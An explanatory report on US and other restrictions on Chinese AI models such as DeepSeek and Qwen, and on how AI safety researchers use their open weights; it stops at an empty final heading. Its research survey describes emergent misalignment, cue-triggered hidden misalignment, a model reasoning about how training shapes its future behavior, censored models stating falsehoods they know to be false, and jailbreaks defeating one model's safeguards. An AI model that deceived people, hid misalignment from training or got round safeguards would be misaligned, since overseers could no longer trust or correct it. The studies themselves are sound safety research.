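# Restrictions on using Chinese AI models in research

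## What is being restricted when a Chinese AI model is banned?

Since early 2025, governments and universities in several countries have restricted the use of AI models made by Chinese companies. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, was the first target and is still the most common one, though some newer measures and proposals also name its competitors. These measures forbid different things, though news reports tend to call them all bans. One Canadian university blocks DeepSeek's website but lets its staff download DeepSeek's model. A US federal order requires civilian agencies to remove products built on that model, whoever sells them. Researchers who study how AI systems behave and fail often run Chinese models on their own machines, so it matters a lot to them whether a rule covers the model itself or only the website.

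### Weights and the companies that publish them

A trained large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns the text it receives into the text it produces. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can run the model. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, and customers use those models over the internet. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for anyone to download. Such a model may be less open than the term "open source" usually implies, because its training data and source code may stay private, as Taboga (2026) notes in *The Reaction of Financial Markets*.

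Four families of Chinese models come up often. DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, makes models of the same name. The best known is R1, which has 671 billion weights and, unusually for its time, showed users the reasoning behind its answers. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud conglomerate, makes Qwen. Moonshot AI makes Kimi, whose K3 version, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Zhipu makes GLM, and its GLM-5.2 was the highest-scoring open-weight model on one widely used index until Kimi K3 appeared. Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax also publish open models.

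Low prices explain much of the spread of Chinese models. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $0.55 per million input tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), while OpenAI charged $15 for its o1-preview model. Because R1's weights were public, any company able to rent enough chips could serve the same model, so, as Taboga points out, DeepSeek could not have charged much more than the cost of the chips. Public weights are also why American companies came to sell access to Chinese models.

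People who download a model's weights can train it further on new examples (fine-tuning), combine it with another model (merging), or store its numbers less precisely so that it fits on smaller hardware (quantization). They can also train a new model on the old one's outputs. Each method produces a derivative model, and its maker doesn't have to keep the original name. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, contrasted this with the Chinese telecom equipment that Congress paid carriers to remove. A crew can find a radio on a cell tower, but it is much harder to trace a model that several firms have adapted, renamed and built into other products.

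### One prompt, three routes

Suppose a researcher at an American university wants R1 to summarize forty interview transcripts that still contain the speakers' names. There are three common ways to give the model a prompt made up of the transcripts and a line of instruction.

The quickest way to use the model is through DeepSeek's own app or website. The researcher opens an account and pastes in the transcripts, which go to DeepSeek's servers in China. The model runs there and returns the summary. DeepSeek now has the transcripts and the researcher's account details. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) objected to this in a July 2026 order, whose main passages appear in Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). The department wrote that opening an account hands over personal information and may let the company track and "digitally fingerprint" the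 user, and that Chinese law gives the state's cyber and intelligence services extensive authority to enter private companies' infrastructure. The University of British Columbia had raised related concerns in March 2025, citing DeepSeek's claim to a right to log keystrokes and its practice of sending some personal data without encryption (UBC, 2025). A program that calls DeepSeek's own interface also sends its prompts to the company.

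The researcher could instead use a copy of R1 run by an American cloud company, which downloads the weights, runs them on its own servers and sells access by the token. The transcripts go to the cloud company under the terms of its contract, and DeepSeek receives nothing unless the cloud company passes it on. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, says it works this way. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, it told Reuters that its Chinese models run "only through approved US-based service providers", which keeps its data separate. Airbnb had an interest in saying so, since two House committees were investigating its use of these models. Still, the arrangement is technically simple and doesn't require Alibaba to handle customers' messages. It does require trust in the American provider, because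 the model runs on that provider's computers.

In local use, the researcher downloads the weights to a university server and runs the model there. The hosting site may record the download, but neither it nor DeepSeek receives the prompt, and the transcripts stay inside the university. Hardware limits local use. At one byte per weight, R1 takes up about 671 gigabytes and Kimi K3 about 2.8 terabytes, far more than a laptop's memory can hold. Laboratories therefore choose smaller models, quantize large ones, or rent a server and load the weights themselves. A rented server falls between local use and a hosted copy because the researcher controls the software but a cloud company owns the machine.

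Running a model locally removes the worry about where prompts go, but the model itself may still be unsafe. DHS wrote in the same order that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and a flaw in the weights would be copied with the file to any server, in any country.

### Where a rule can apply

The narrowest rules restrict only the app or website. UBC restricts DeepSeek's mobile, desktop and browser versions, which it judges a high risk to privacy and security. In the same notice, it expressly permits use of the model downloaded from a reputable source, which it describes as "not currently known to be high risk", so UBC researchers can still run R1.

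Other rules apply to particular devices or networks. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46*, a February 2025 executive order, bars state employees and contractors from downloading or using DeepSeek's applications on equipment that the state owns or leases. It also bars anyone, including a visitor with a private phone, from using those applications over the state's wireless networks. UBC's restriction extends to personal devices that their owners use for university business or to log in to university systems.

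Government purchasing is a third point of control, and restricting it also affects companies whose only dealing with China is downloading a model. The DHS order directs federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove those they have. It also covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Under that clause, an American software firm that runs R1 on a server in Ohio can lose its federal customers even if it has never sent DeepSeek any data. TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China* notes that agencies now have to consider what powers the software they buy.

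A funder can attach conditions to a grant or contract, and a university that takes the money agrees to them. This gives a government influence over laboratories even if it does not run them or own their computers. A condition may apply only to the funded project, or it may also apply to equipment bought with the grant, including when it is later used for work unrelated to the funder.

Last, a government can change the developer's legal status without mentioning AI models. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties to whom exports need a license, including Zhipu, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security. The Pentagon's 1260H list, named after a section of a defense act, covers companies that it says aid China's military. In June 2026 that list grew to 188 firms, among them Alibaba, which denied military ties and threatened legal action. A ban on direct defense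 contracts with the listed firms took effect on June 30, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). Neither list, on its face, restricts running a model. The Entity List controls what Americans send to Zhipu, not what they receive from it, such as a download of its GLM model. But a listing tends to make lawyers and procurement officers wary, and drafters of later rules can refer to it.

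### Rules about the service and rules about the developer

Most of these measures are either service-based or developer-based. A service-based rule applies when someone uses the developer's own app, website or interface. A developer-based rule applies because of who made the model, wherever it runs. Under a service-based rule, the researcher with the transcripts can't use DeepSeek's app but can still use the American cloud copy or run the model locally. A developer-based rule can prohibit all three for the people and institutions it covers.

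UBC's rule is plainly service-based, while the DHS order is developer-based because of its clause on third-party products. Virginia's order is harder to classify. It covers the DeepSeek app and "any other application developed by DeepSeek", so it depends on the developer but is limited to applications, and it is unclear whether a file of weights counts as one.

The reasons behind a rule do not always match its scope. Nearly all the risks that DHS listed come from the hosted service: servers in China, data gathered when users open accounts, prompts that could yield intelligence on government programs, and security flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. KSL's *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems*, a Reuters report, lists much the same risks. None of them arises when an American company runs the weights on its own machines, yet the order covers that company's product too.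 The only warning that supports so wide a scope is that the models themselves "may" contain malware and vulnerabilities.

Some measures that news reports count as bans on Chinese AI come from rules that would apply to a chatbot from any country. Reuters lists the Navy among the agencies that have banned DeepSeek on government devices, but according to TechSpot, the Navy clarified that its January 2025 warning to personnel reflected existing limits on using any publicly accessible generative AI, including ChatGPT, for official work. The House of Representatives barred Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 because congressional data might reach cloud services that the House had not approved. In September 2025, it announced a rollout of Copilot with added protections. A change in data handling can be enough to lift restrictions of this kind.

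### From one app to a list of developers

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Within a month, the executive branches of Texas, New York and Virginia had responded, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills to keep DeepSeek and other Chinese models off state devices, according to the law blog Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). South Korea's foreign, trade and defense ministries blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025. Section 1532 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, bars DeepSeek from Pentagon systems and contract work. A DHS order of July 24, 2026, which was not made public until October, extended the restrictions to civilian agencies. By then Congress was considering wider measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight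 Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a provision in the Senate's next defense bill that names ten developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, and covers derivative models. The provision was still a proposal in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only a Senate committee.

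The latest reports, from the second half of November 2026, describe no general US ban on the private use of Chinese models. According to the Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), the DHS order governs agencies' systems and purchases, and private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came out, Uko's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (2026) relayed reports of a renewed effort inside the administration to ban Chinese models, and noted that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce.

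By November 18, officials were considering a milder measure, three people told Reuters. It would require companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, in order to discourage that use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters also reported that US officials had "stopped short of restricting or taking punitive action" against Chinese AI companies, which is too sweeping given the DHS order and Alibaba's place on the Pentagon's list. But the statement is consistent with the other reports on private use, and a disclosure rule would make little sense if that use were already illegal.

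According to the eCFR, the government's online code of federal regulations, the regulation behind orders like the one from DHS does not require non-federal bodies to remove or exclude anything, except where an order applies to federal contractors and their subcontractors. A private university can also be a federal contractor, so one of its researchers may be free to run Qwen at home but barred from running it on a machine that belongs to a defense project.

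## How much do safety researchers rely on Qwen, DeepSeek and other Chinese weights?

A rule against running Qwen has no effect on a laboratory that never uses it. The broadest evidence on who uses it comes from published papers. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched the full text of about 21 million scientific articles for the names of language models and counted the papers that used one.

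### Qwen in the scientific literature

Many model names are also ordinary words, and a paper can discuss a model without using it, so Dunivin filtered the papers in stages. A dictionary of 159 name roots picked out candidate passages. For ambiguous names such as "Gemini" or "Falcon", a classifier (a small language model trained for one sorting task) checked that the passage meant the AI model. A second classifier judged whether the paper's authors had trained, tested or otherwise used the model, or had only mentioned it. A third removed disclosure statements, which mostly report that a chatbot helped with the manuscript. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, itself a Chinese model, labeled the training passages for the first two classifiers, after Dunivin had compared its labels with hand-coded ones. In cross-validation, the second classifier matched DeepSeek's labels 89% of the time. The final set contained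 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

Dunivin then separated papers that use a single model family from papers that use several. Those with one family are more likely to use the model as a tool to study some other question, while those with several more often compare the models themselves. Dunivin calls this a crude proxy, but the distinction affects how to interpret the figures, which all cover January to June 2026.

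| Model family | Share of 16,125 papers using one family | Share of 29,000 papers using several |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Kimi (Moonshot AI) | 0.1% | 4.8% |
| Llama (Meta) | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| Gemma (Google) | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral (Mistral AI, France) | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI) | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Any open-weight family | 44.0% | 87.2% |

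Of the papers that used only one model family, 7,097 used an open-weight family. Qwen accounts for 49.9% of those 7,097 papers, and Chinese families together account for 60.5%, or about 27% of all one-family papers. OpenAI's GPT models still led the one-family papers with 44.2%, down from 80.9% in 2023. Among papers that used several families, GPT appeared in 64.6% and Qwen in nearly as many, but a paper that runs eight models to fill out a comparison may not depend much on any one of them.

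Much of the use of Chinese models comes from China. Dunivin estimated, after adjusting for date and research field, that 37.1% of one-family papers with a Chinese institutional affiliation used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no observed link to China. For an American or European laboratory, the 9.2% figure is probably a better guide than the 22.0% for Qwen across all countries. It is also less certain, because Dunivin could find an author's country for only 39.5% of the one-family Qwen papers from 2026.

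The data also leave out much of what would determine a restriction's effect. Dunivin recorded which model family each paper used, but not whether the team sent prompts to Alibaba's servers or ran the weights locally. A service-based rule would stop only the use of the servers. The main counts combine all sizes and versions of Qwen, and the dictionary can miss derivative models with new names. Dunivin adds that the study cannot separate price, performance, language and access as reasons for choosing a model. The study sorts papers by fields such as computer science, medicine and psychology, and has no category for safety research.

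### What is known about safety research

No one appears to have published a count of which models AI safety papers use. The closest substitute is WIRED's analysis of more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand*, Qwen models appeared in more than 60 papers by US authors. That count covers all of machine learning, and it can't be converted to a share without the total number of US papers.

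Still, safety researchers may well need open weights more than most scientists do. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) sorts what researchers do with language models into eight kinds of use. Only prompting (sending text in and reading what comes out) works about as well on a closed model. Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals mostly require the weights, because closed developers offer only limited fine-tuning and very little access to internals. Much of safety research consists of these two activities.

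Researchers were doing work that required model weights before Qwen became popular and good Chinese weights were available. Miller and colleagues looked for papers from 2019 to 2024 that required the weights of eight model families, and found 258 matches. Of these, 17 were for the two Qwen families in their sample and 108 were for Llama-2 and Llama-3. They picked well-cited papers, which favors older models, but that alone can't explain the large contrast with Dunivin's 2026 figures.

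### Emergent misalignment

The evidence for safety research consists of individual studies. Several concern emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in general. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how Jan Betley of the nonprofit Truthful AI and his colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The resulting model praised the Nazis and suggested poisoning a tiresome husband with antifreeze muffins. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set.

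So the first striking result did not depend on Chinese weights. Betley's group also tried Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, but Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) note in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* that the effect was much weaker in those models. Later groups produced it reliably in models with as few as half a billion weights. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This made it possible for laboratories with modest hardware to study the problem, and Kaczér and colleagues chose smaller open models for reproducibility and cost.

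*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used the weights of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to make three fine-tuned models, one each for medicine, finance and sports. On 168 prompts outside those subjects, with eight answers to each, the models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The paper also measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's probabilities toward the misaligned answer in fixed pairs of one misaligned and one acceptable answer. For each model, the probabilities shifted toward the misaligned answer in 49 or 50 of 50 pairs. Those pairs came from the medical model's own output, so a high score was likely, but nine of ten pairs in a separate validation set shifted the same way.

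To look for a shared mechanism, the researchers then swapped the contributions of attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. This requires a copy of the model whose internal numbers can be read and overwritten while it runs. Outsiders cannot do this with GPT-4o, but the method does not require a Chinese model.

Other studies use Qwen to check whether a result from a closed model holds elsewhere. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines whether common remedies remove emergent misalignment or only hide it until a cue in the prompt brings it back. In earlier tests with GPT-4.1, the model did better when trained on its own answers than on another model's. The researchers repeated the test on Qwen3-32B with 5,000 requests for security advice. Plain bad advice made the model misaligned in 51.4% of cases when GPT-4.1 had written the answers, and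 in 46.4% when Qwen had written them. When the training data presented the bad advice as educational, the rate fell to 0.4%, and the cue raised it only to 3.3%. Using Qwen's own answers lowered that to 1.3%, a small gain because little misalignment was left to remove. The researchers trained the model through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service, so they did not need to host the weights themselves. A rule that stopped Tinker from offering Qwen would still have blocked the experiment.

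The case for Chinese models looks strongest in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested 12 open models and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, each with more than 200 billion weights. Without Chinese models, its results might have suggested that the problem barely exists in open weights. But larger models also showed more severe misalignment (a correlation of 0.67), so size may explain the result rather than Chinese origin. The paper suggests that smaller models fall below a threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the rates of 27% to 35% that another paper found in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, though the two papers measured misalignment differently. The proposed remedy also requires control over training, because it involves saving copies of the model during training and stopping before the misalignment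 develops, which in most cases preserves over 90% of task performance.

### Reading a model's reasoning

DeepSeek's R1 and many later Chinese models write out their reasoning before they answer, and some safety research depends more on that text than on the weights. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) reports an observation from transcripts of routine tests at Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behavior. In its reasoning, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that its outputs might be used as training data, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. No one had prompted it to do so, and the test environments did not mention training.

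This worries the authors because a model with bad goals could reason the same way and behave well in training to keep those goals. In the examples they found, GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developer wanted. The final answers alone would have shown little of this, but anyone using a service that displays the model's reasoning could have seen it without downloading anything. Højmark and Newman argue that researchers need to follow this kind of reasoning throughout training. Public weights don't allow that, because a download contains only the finished model.

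Researchers need a model's weights when they want to change its reasoning as well as read it. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) studied whether reasoning can itself make models misaligned, partly by fine-tuning them on worked-out reasoning. For models such as Qwen3-4B, the training data placed the intermediate steps between the special markers that separate the model's thinking from its answer. A separate test prompted models with sample reasoning that relied on shortcuts. Qwen3-4B's misalignment rate rose by 10.00% with these samples and by 8.67% with ordinary sample reasoning. For a larger Qwen3 model, the rate rose by 6.69% with shortcuts and 9.36% with ordinary reasoning, so the shortcuts made no consistent difference in these two models.

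### Why researchers choose these families

*When Thinking Backfires* uses four matched pairs of models, each with one model that uses all its weights for every token and one that uses only some of them. The models were chosen partly because they were widely used and could be fine-tuned on four graphics processors. One pair comes from Qwen3, and the other three come from Microsoft's Phi, the Allen Institute's OLMo and France's Mistral.

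Few model families match Qwen's range of sizes and training stages. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) compared 23 open-weight models, including base models trained only on the initial text, versions trained to follow instructions, and versions specialized in detecting unsafe content. Fourteen of the 23 were Qwen3 models, including five of the seven base models, and they ranged from 0.6 billion to 235 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss models were included only in the last two versions, which makes them a poor choice for studying what safety training changed. It is easier to vary size or training stage while holding the developer constant with Qwen than with the other families in that study.

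Licenses also help, though not every Qwen model has a permissive one. *Atlas-Alignment* (2025) lists the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 license, and a small Llama model trained on R1's outputs under the similarly permissive MIT license. Meta and Google, by contrast, attach custom terms to Llama and Gemma. But Alibaba also released the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5, the size used in the attention-head study, under a custom research license.

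Software support is a weaker reason to choose Qwen. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), an interpretability study of how models count letters, ran Qwen2.5, Gemma-2 and Llama-3 models in the same library, TransformerLens, on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. At that scale, the American models were just as easy to load.

### When the Chinese model is the point

Most of these studies use Qwen as a convenient test subject. Their questions concern language models in general, so the researchers could in principle have used another family, though switching would have taken time and made the results harder to compare. Other researchers study a Chinese model because of something its developer did to it, or because many people run it, and they could not answer the same question with a substitute.

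*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) is the clearest example. Researchers who test lie detectors need a model that states falsehoods while knowing the truth. They usually train one to lie, but such a model may be unrealistically easy to catch. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. Qwen3 often makes false claims about these subjects but occasionally answers correctly, so it evidently has the knowledge. Casademunt, who works at Harvard, and her colleagues chose two Qwen3 models that each fit on one graphics processor, so that others could study the internals. Their test set has 90 questions that Qwen3 tended to answer inaccurately, drawn from 960 generated by GPT-5.2, and more than 1,500 facts to check the answers against.

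Several of the study's methods require access to the weights. Among the most reliable ways to get more truthful answers were fine-tuning the models on honest answers to unrelated questions and having them continue plain text without the usual chat formatting. To detect lies, the researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity. These did nearly as well as asking the model to judge its own answers, which came close to the accuracy of an uncensored model. The best methods for getting truthful answers also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, though none removed every falsehood. The researchers had considered a Llama model trained on R1's outputs, but dropped it because it lied much less often than R1 and so could not replace it. They suspect this was because the underlying Llama model was uncensored.

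Researchers also have reason to study these models because they are widely deployed. *The ATOM Report* (2026), a survey of open models, put Qwen's share of the derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing weights, at 69% by February 2026. A weakness in Qwen may therefore appear in many models built from it, and testing Llama would not reveal it.

Research on misuse raises the same issue. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic tested Zhipu's GLM-5.3 because it can build working cyberattacks on its own (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026). In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in the comparison. But the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had ranked GLM-5.3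 first among open-weight models in cyber ability in its own assessment, published twelve days earlier.

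## What does US federal law forbid today, and to whom?

As of early December 2026, federal rules on Chinese AI apply to government agencies and to the companies and universities under contract with them. The most detailed rule is Section 1532 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law in which Congress sets Pentagon policy. The act became law on December 18, 2025, according to an editorial note on CustomsMobile, and its deadlines run from that day.

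### DeepSeek at the Pentagon

Section 1532 of the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until January 17, 2026, to require the "exclusion and removal" of "covered artificial intelligence" from the department's systems and devices. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the section's full text.

That term covers AI developed by DeepSeek, by High Flyer, the hedge fund that owns DeepSeek, or by any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20 percent stake, directly or indirectly. No other Chinese developer is named. Because "supported" is undefined, the term could include AI from a small startup that took High Flyer's help years ago. It also includes "successor" AI, which the law firm Freshfields thinks could raise complex questions in practice (*AI Supply Chain and Security*).

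The rule depends on who developed the model, not where it runs. A copy of DeepSeek's R1 on a Pentagon server with no internet connection violates it, just as DeepSeek's app on a Pentagon phone does.

Section 1532 requires the Secretary to remove the software, but in practice it limits everyone who works on the department's machines, including military personnel, civilian employees and contractors' staff with government laptops. It also limits researchers at the department's own laboratories and at schools such as the Naval Postgraduate School. A visitor's private laptop is not a department device, so the section doesn't apply to it, although a base or laboratory may have its own rules about what visitors bring in.

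A separate clause bars contractors, while a contract with the department is running, from using covered AI "with respect to the performance of a contract with the Department". The ban therefore applies to work on the contract, not to the whole institution. For example, if one group at a university has a Pentagon contract to study how language models fail under attack, it can't use R1 for that study, even on the university's own server. Another group on the same campus that studies emergent misalignment with private money can still run R1, because its work is unrelated to the contract.

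Merely storing R1 on a server that both groups share probably doesn't count as "use" in performing the contract, but having an R1-based coding assistant write software for the contract almost certainly does. The clause mentions only contracts, but the Pentagon funds much university research through grants, which have their own conditions.

Freshfields expects the Pentagon to make companies certify that they comply before they win a contract, and expects subcontractors and lower-tier suppliers to face the same requirement. A false certification can lead to a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from contractors who lie to it.

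### Qwen, Kimi and GLM at the Pentagon

Section 1532 treats other Chinese developers differently, and several published summaries miss this. It has a second defined term, "covered artificial intelligence company", which is much wider than "covered artificial intelligence". It means a company that produces or provides AI models or applications and meets any one of these conditions:

- it is on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List, which brings together several US trade blacklists;
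- it is on the Pentagon's 1260H list;
- it is domiciled in a "covered nation", meaning China, Russia, Iran or North Korea;
- it is under foreign ownership, control or influence from one of those countries, and the Secretary finds that nothing has been done to offset this.

Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu all appear to qualify. Congress told the Secretary to "consider issuing" guidance that would remove such a company's AI from Pentagon systems if the Secretary determines that the AI poses a risk to national security. The deadline for considering this was also January 17, 2026. Congress did not ban these companies' models, and the Secretary could have complied by considering the guidance without issuing it.

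| | DeepSeek, High Flyer and firms tied to it | Other covered companies, such as Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon systems and devices | The Secretary must require removal | The Secretary must consider guidance requiring removal |
| Contractors, in performing a Pentagon contract | May not use the AI | May not use the AI if the Secretary has issued guidance on it |
| Finding of a security risk | Not needed | Needed |

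If the Secretary issues guidance on Qwen, the ban on contractors' use of it takes effect automatically, without a new vote in Congress. A laboratory with a Pentagon contract could then lose the use of Qwen on that contract.

It is uncertain whether the Secretary has issued any such guidance. None seems to be public, but that is only weak evidence that none exists, because Section 1532 doesn't require the Secretary to publish guidance or to announce a decision not to issue any. The Senate's proposal to name ten developers in the next defense act suggests that its drafters did not think the Pentagon had already dealt with them, though Congress does sometimes turn an agency's existing policy into law. A contractor who wants to be sure would have to ask the Pentagon office that manages the contract.

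Many readers will know Section 1532 only from summaries, some of which describe a much larger ban. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a prohibition on AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer "or systems from covered nations". The law firm WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* likewise extends the ban to AI from all four covered nations, and adds that no contractor may use it. Freshfields notes that DeepSeek and High Flyer are the main targets, but treats the definition of a covered company as part of the definition of covered AI. The summary at the top of AGORA's copy of the statute also conflates the two terms, although the statute keeps them separate. AGORA marks that summary as awaiting review by a second editor.

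The error matters most for Qwen, the open-weight family that researchers use most. A university lawyer who relied on one of these summaries would prohibit Qwen, although the statute itself bars only DeepSeek, which is much less common. Congress has not required the wider reading, but the lawyer might still choose it out of caution, since the Secretary can extend the ban at any time and a false certification is costly.

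### The waiver for research

The Secretary can waive any of these prohibitions case by case, for the department's own systems or for a contractor, if the waiver is "necessary" for one of four purposes. The one closest to academic work is "scientifically valid research", a term Congress took from the Education Sciences Reform Act of 2002. In that law, it includes both basic and applied research, provided that the design and interpretation are sound. The other three purposes are evaluation, training, testing or other analysis needed for national security; military and intelligence operations, such as counterterrorism; and "mission critical functions".

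Much safety research could fit the wording. If the Pentagon hired a university to find out whether R1 can be tricked into writing malware, the work would count as both research and national security testing, and it would require R1 itself. A waiver seems harder to justify as "necessary" for a study of language models in general that uses R1, since a Llama model might work as well. Most studies that use Chinese weights are of this general kind.

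The waiver is also discretionary. The Secretary "may" grant one, but researchers have no right to it, and the section sets no application procedure or deadline for an answer. If the Secretary grants a waiver, the department must take whatever steps the Secretary considers necessary to reduce the risks, which for an open-weight model might mean running it on an isolated machine. The Secretary doesn't have to publish waivers, so outsiders can't easily tell how often researchers get them.

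### Alibaba and the 1260H list

The Pentagon added Alibaba to the 1260H list on June 8, 2026. The listing limits what the Pentagon buys. It brings no direct sanctions, according to *China's Alibaba wins court ruling over Pentagon ban* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report. Private companies and universities can still do business with Alibaba and download its Qwen models.

The purchasing bans take effect in stages. The ban on direct contracts, in force since June 30, 2026, barely affects the use of Qwen's weights, because anyone can download them for free without a contract with Alibaba. In 2027 the restrictions should extend to listed companies' products and services that the Pentagon buys through other suppliers, which could matter more. Suppose an American firm downloads Qwen, builds it into a program that sorts maintenance records, and sells the program to the Air Force. One could argue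 that the Air Force is not buying anything of Alibaba's, since the firm paid Alibaba nothing, or that Qwen is Alibaba's product even though it was free. A supplier with Qwen in its software has reason to settle that question before the 2027 rule takes effect.

The listing also makes Alibaba a covered company under Section 1532, but this probably changed little, because Alibaba is headquartered in Hangzhou and very likely met the definition already. For the same reason, removing Alibaba from the list would not remove Qwen from the Secretary's authority.

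Alibaba sued in June to challenge its listing, as CNA's *Alibaba sues Pentagon over blacklist designation* (2026) reported. The company argues that the Pentagon has no evidence that it has ties to China's military, and that its technology serves business, retail and logistics. The court has since ruled for Alibaba twice, but both rulings concern a separate law about lobbyists. They did not strike down the blacklisting, though headlines about them can give that impression.

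That law took effect at the end of June. It bars the Pentagon from contracting with a company whose lobbyists also work for a company on the 1260H list. For example, an aircraft maker that shares a lobbying firm with Alibaba can keep selling to the Air Force only if it leaves the firm or the firm drops Alibaba. Alibaba lost all its lobbyists as firms chose to drop it, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba gets reprieve on lobbying ban tied to US blacklist* (2026).

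On July 5, a federal judge in northern California granted Alibaba a temporary reprieve from the lobbying law while she considered whether it was constitutional. The Department of Defense carried out the order in a memo (2026) that waived the lobbying prohibition for Alibaba Group Holding and its US arm. On October 26, the judge ordered the administration to stop enforcing the prohibition against companies that lobby for Alibaba, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Alibaba Wins Ruling on Lobbying Ban Tied to US Blacklisting* (2026). Alibaba can again hire lobbyists who also represent Pentagon suppliers, which may help it fight the listing. It remained on the list after the October ruling, and its challenge was still pending. Neither order changed who may run Qwen or what the Pentagon may buy.

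Other Chinese companies have gone to court over the same list, and the biotechnology firm WuXi AppTec has done better than Alibaba. In August 2026, a federal court granted it a preliminary injunction that blocked its listing before the final decision. A similar order for Alibaba would presumably lift the Pentagon's purchasing bans while it lasted. The drone maker DJI appealed its own listing, also in August, and two subsidiaries of the carmaker BYD challenged the lobbying law in September.

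### The intelligence agencies

The same defense act includes a narrower rule for the intelligence agencies, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*. Section 6604 instructs the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees these agencies, to write standards that require DeepSeek's removal, but it does not ban DeepSeek outright. The first version was due within 60 days, by February 16, 2026.

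The standards cover "national security systems", a legal term for computers that handle classified information or support intelligence and military operations. They apply whether an intelligence agency, a contractor, or someone else acting on the agency's behalf runs the system. A university that operates a classified computing facility for an intelligence agency would have to remove DeepSeek from that facility, but not from its ordinary campus machines, even if the people who use them also work on the intelligence contract. Section 1532, by contrast, applies to work on a Pentagon contract whatever machine the contractor uses. Freshfields describes both sections as bans on using covered AI while performing contracts, which is accurate only for the Pentagon section.

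Section 6604 also covers less of what DeepSeek makes, applying to "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service". That plainly includes the phone app and probably the programming interface, since a later version of either would be a successor service. It is doubtful whether a file of weights alone is an "application". Virginia's executive order raises the same doubt, but under Section 6604 the Director can settle it by specifying in the standards what agencies must remove.

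Researchers get somewhat better treatment than under Section 1532. The standards "shall include" exceptions for national security purposes and research activities, along with rules for reducing the risks. The Director therefore has to provide for research in advance, whereas under Section 1532 the Secretary of Defense may decline to grant a waiver. How much this helps depends on how the Director wrote the exceptions. Few academic safety researchers work on national security systems, so the section probably has little direct effect on the field.

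### NASA, Commerce and other civilian agencies

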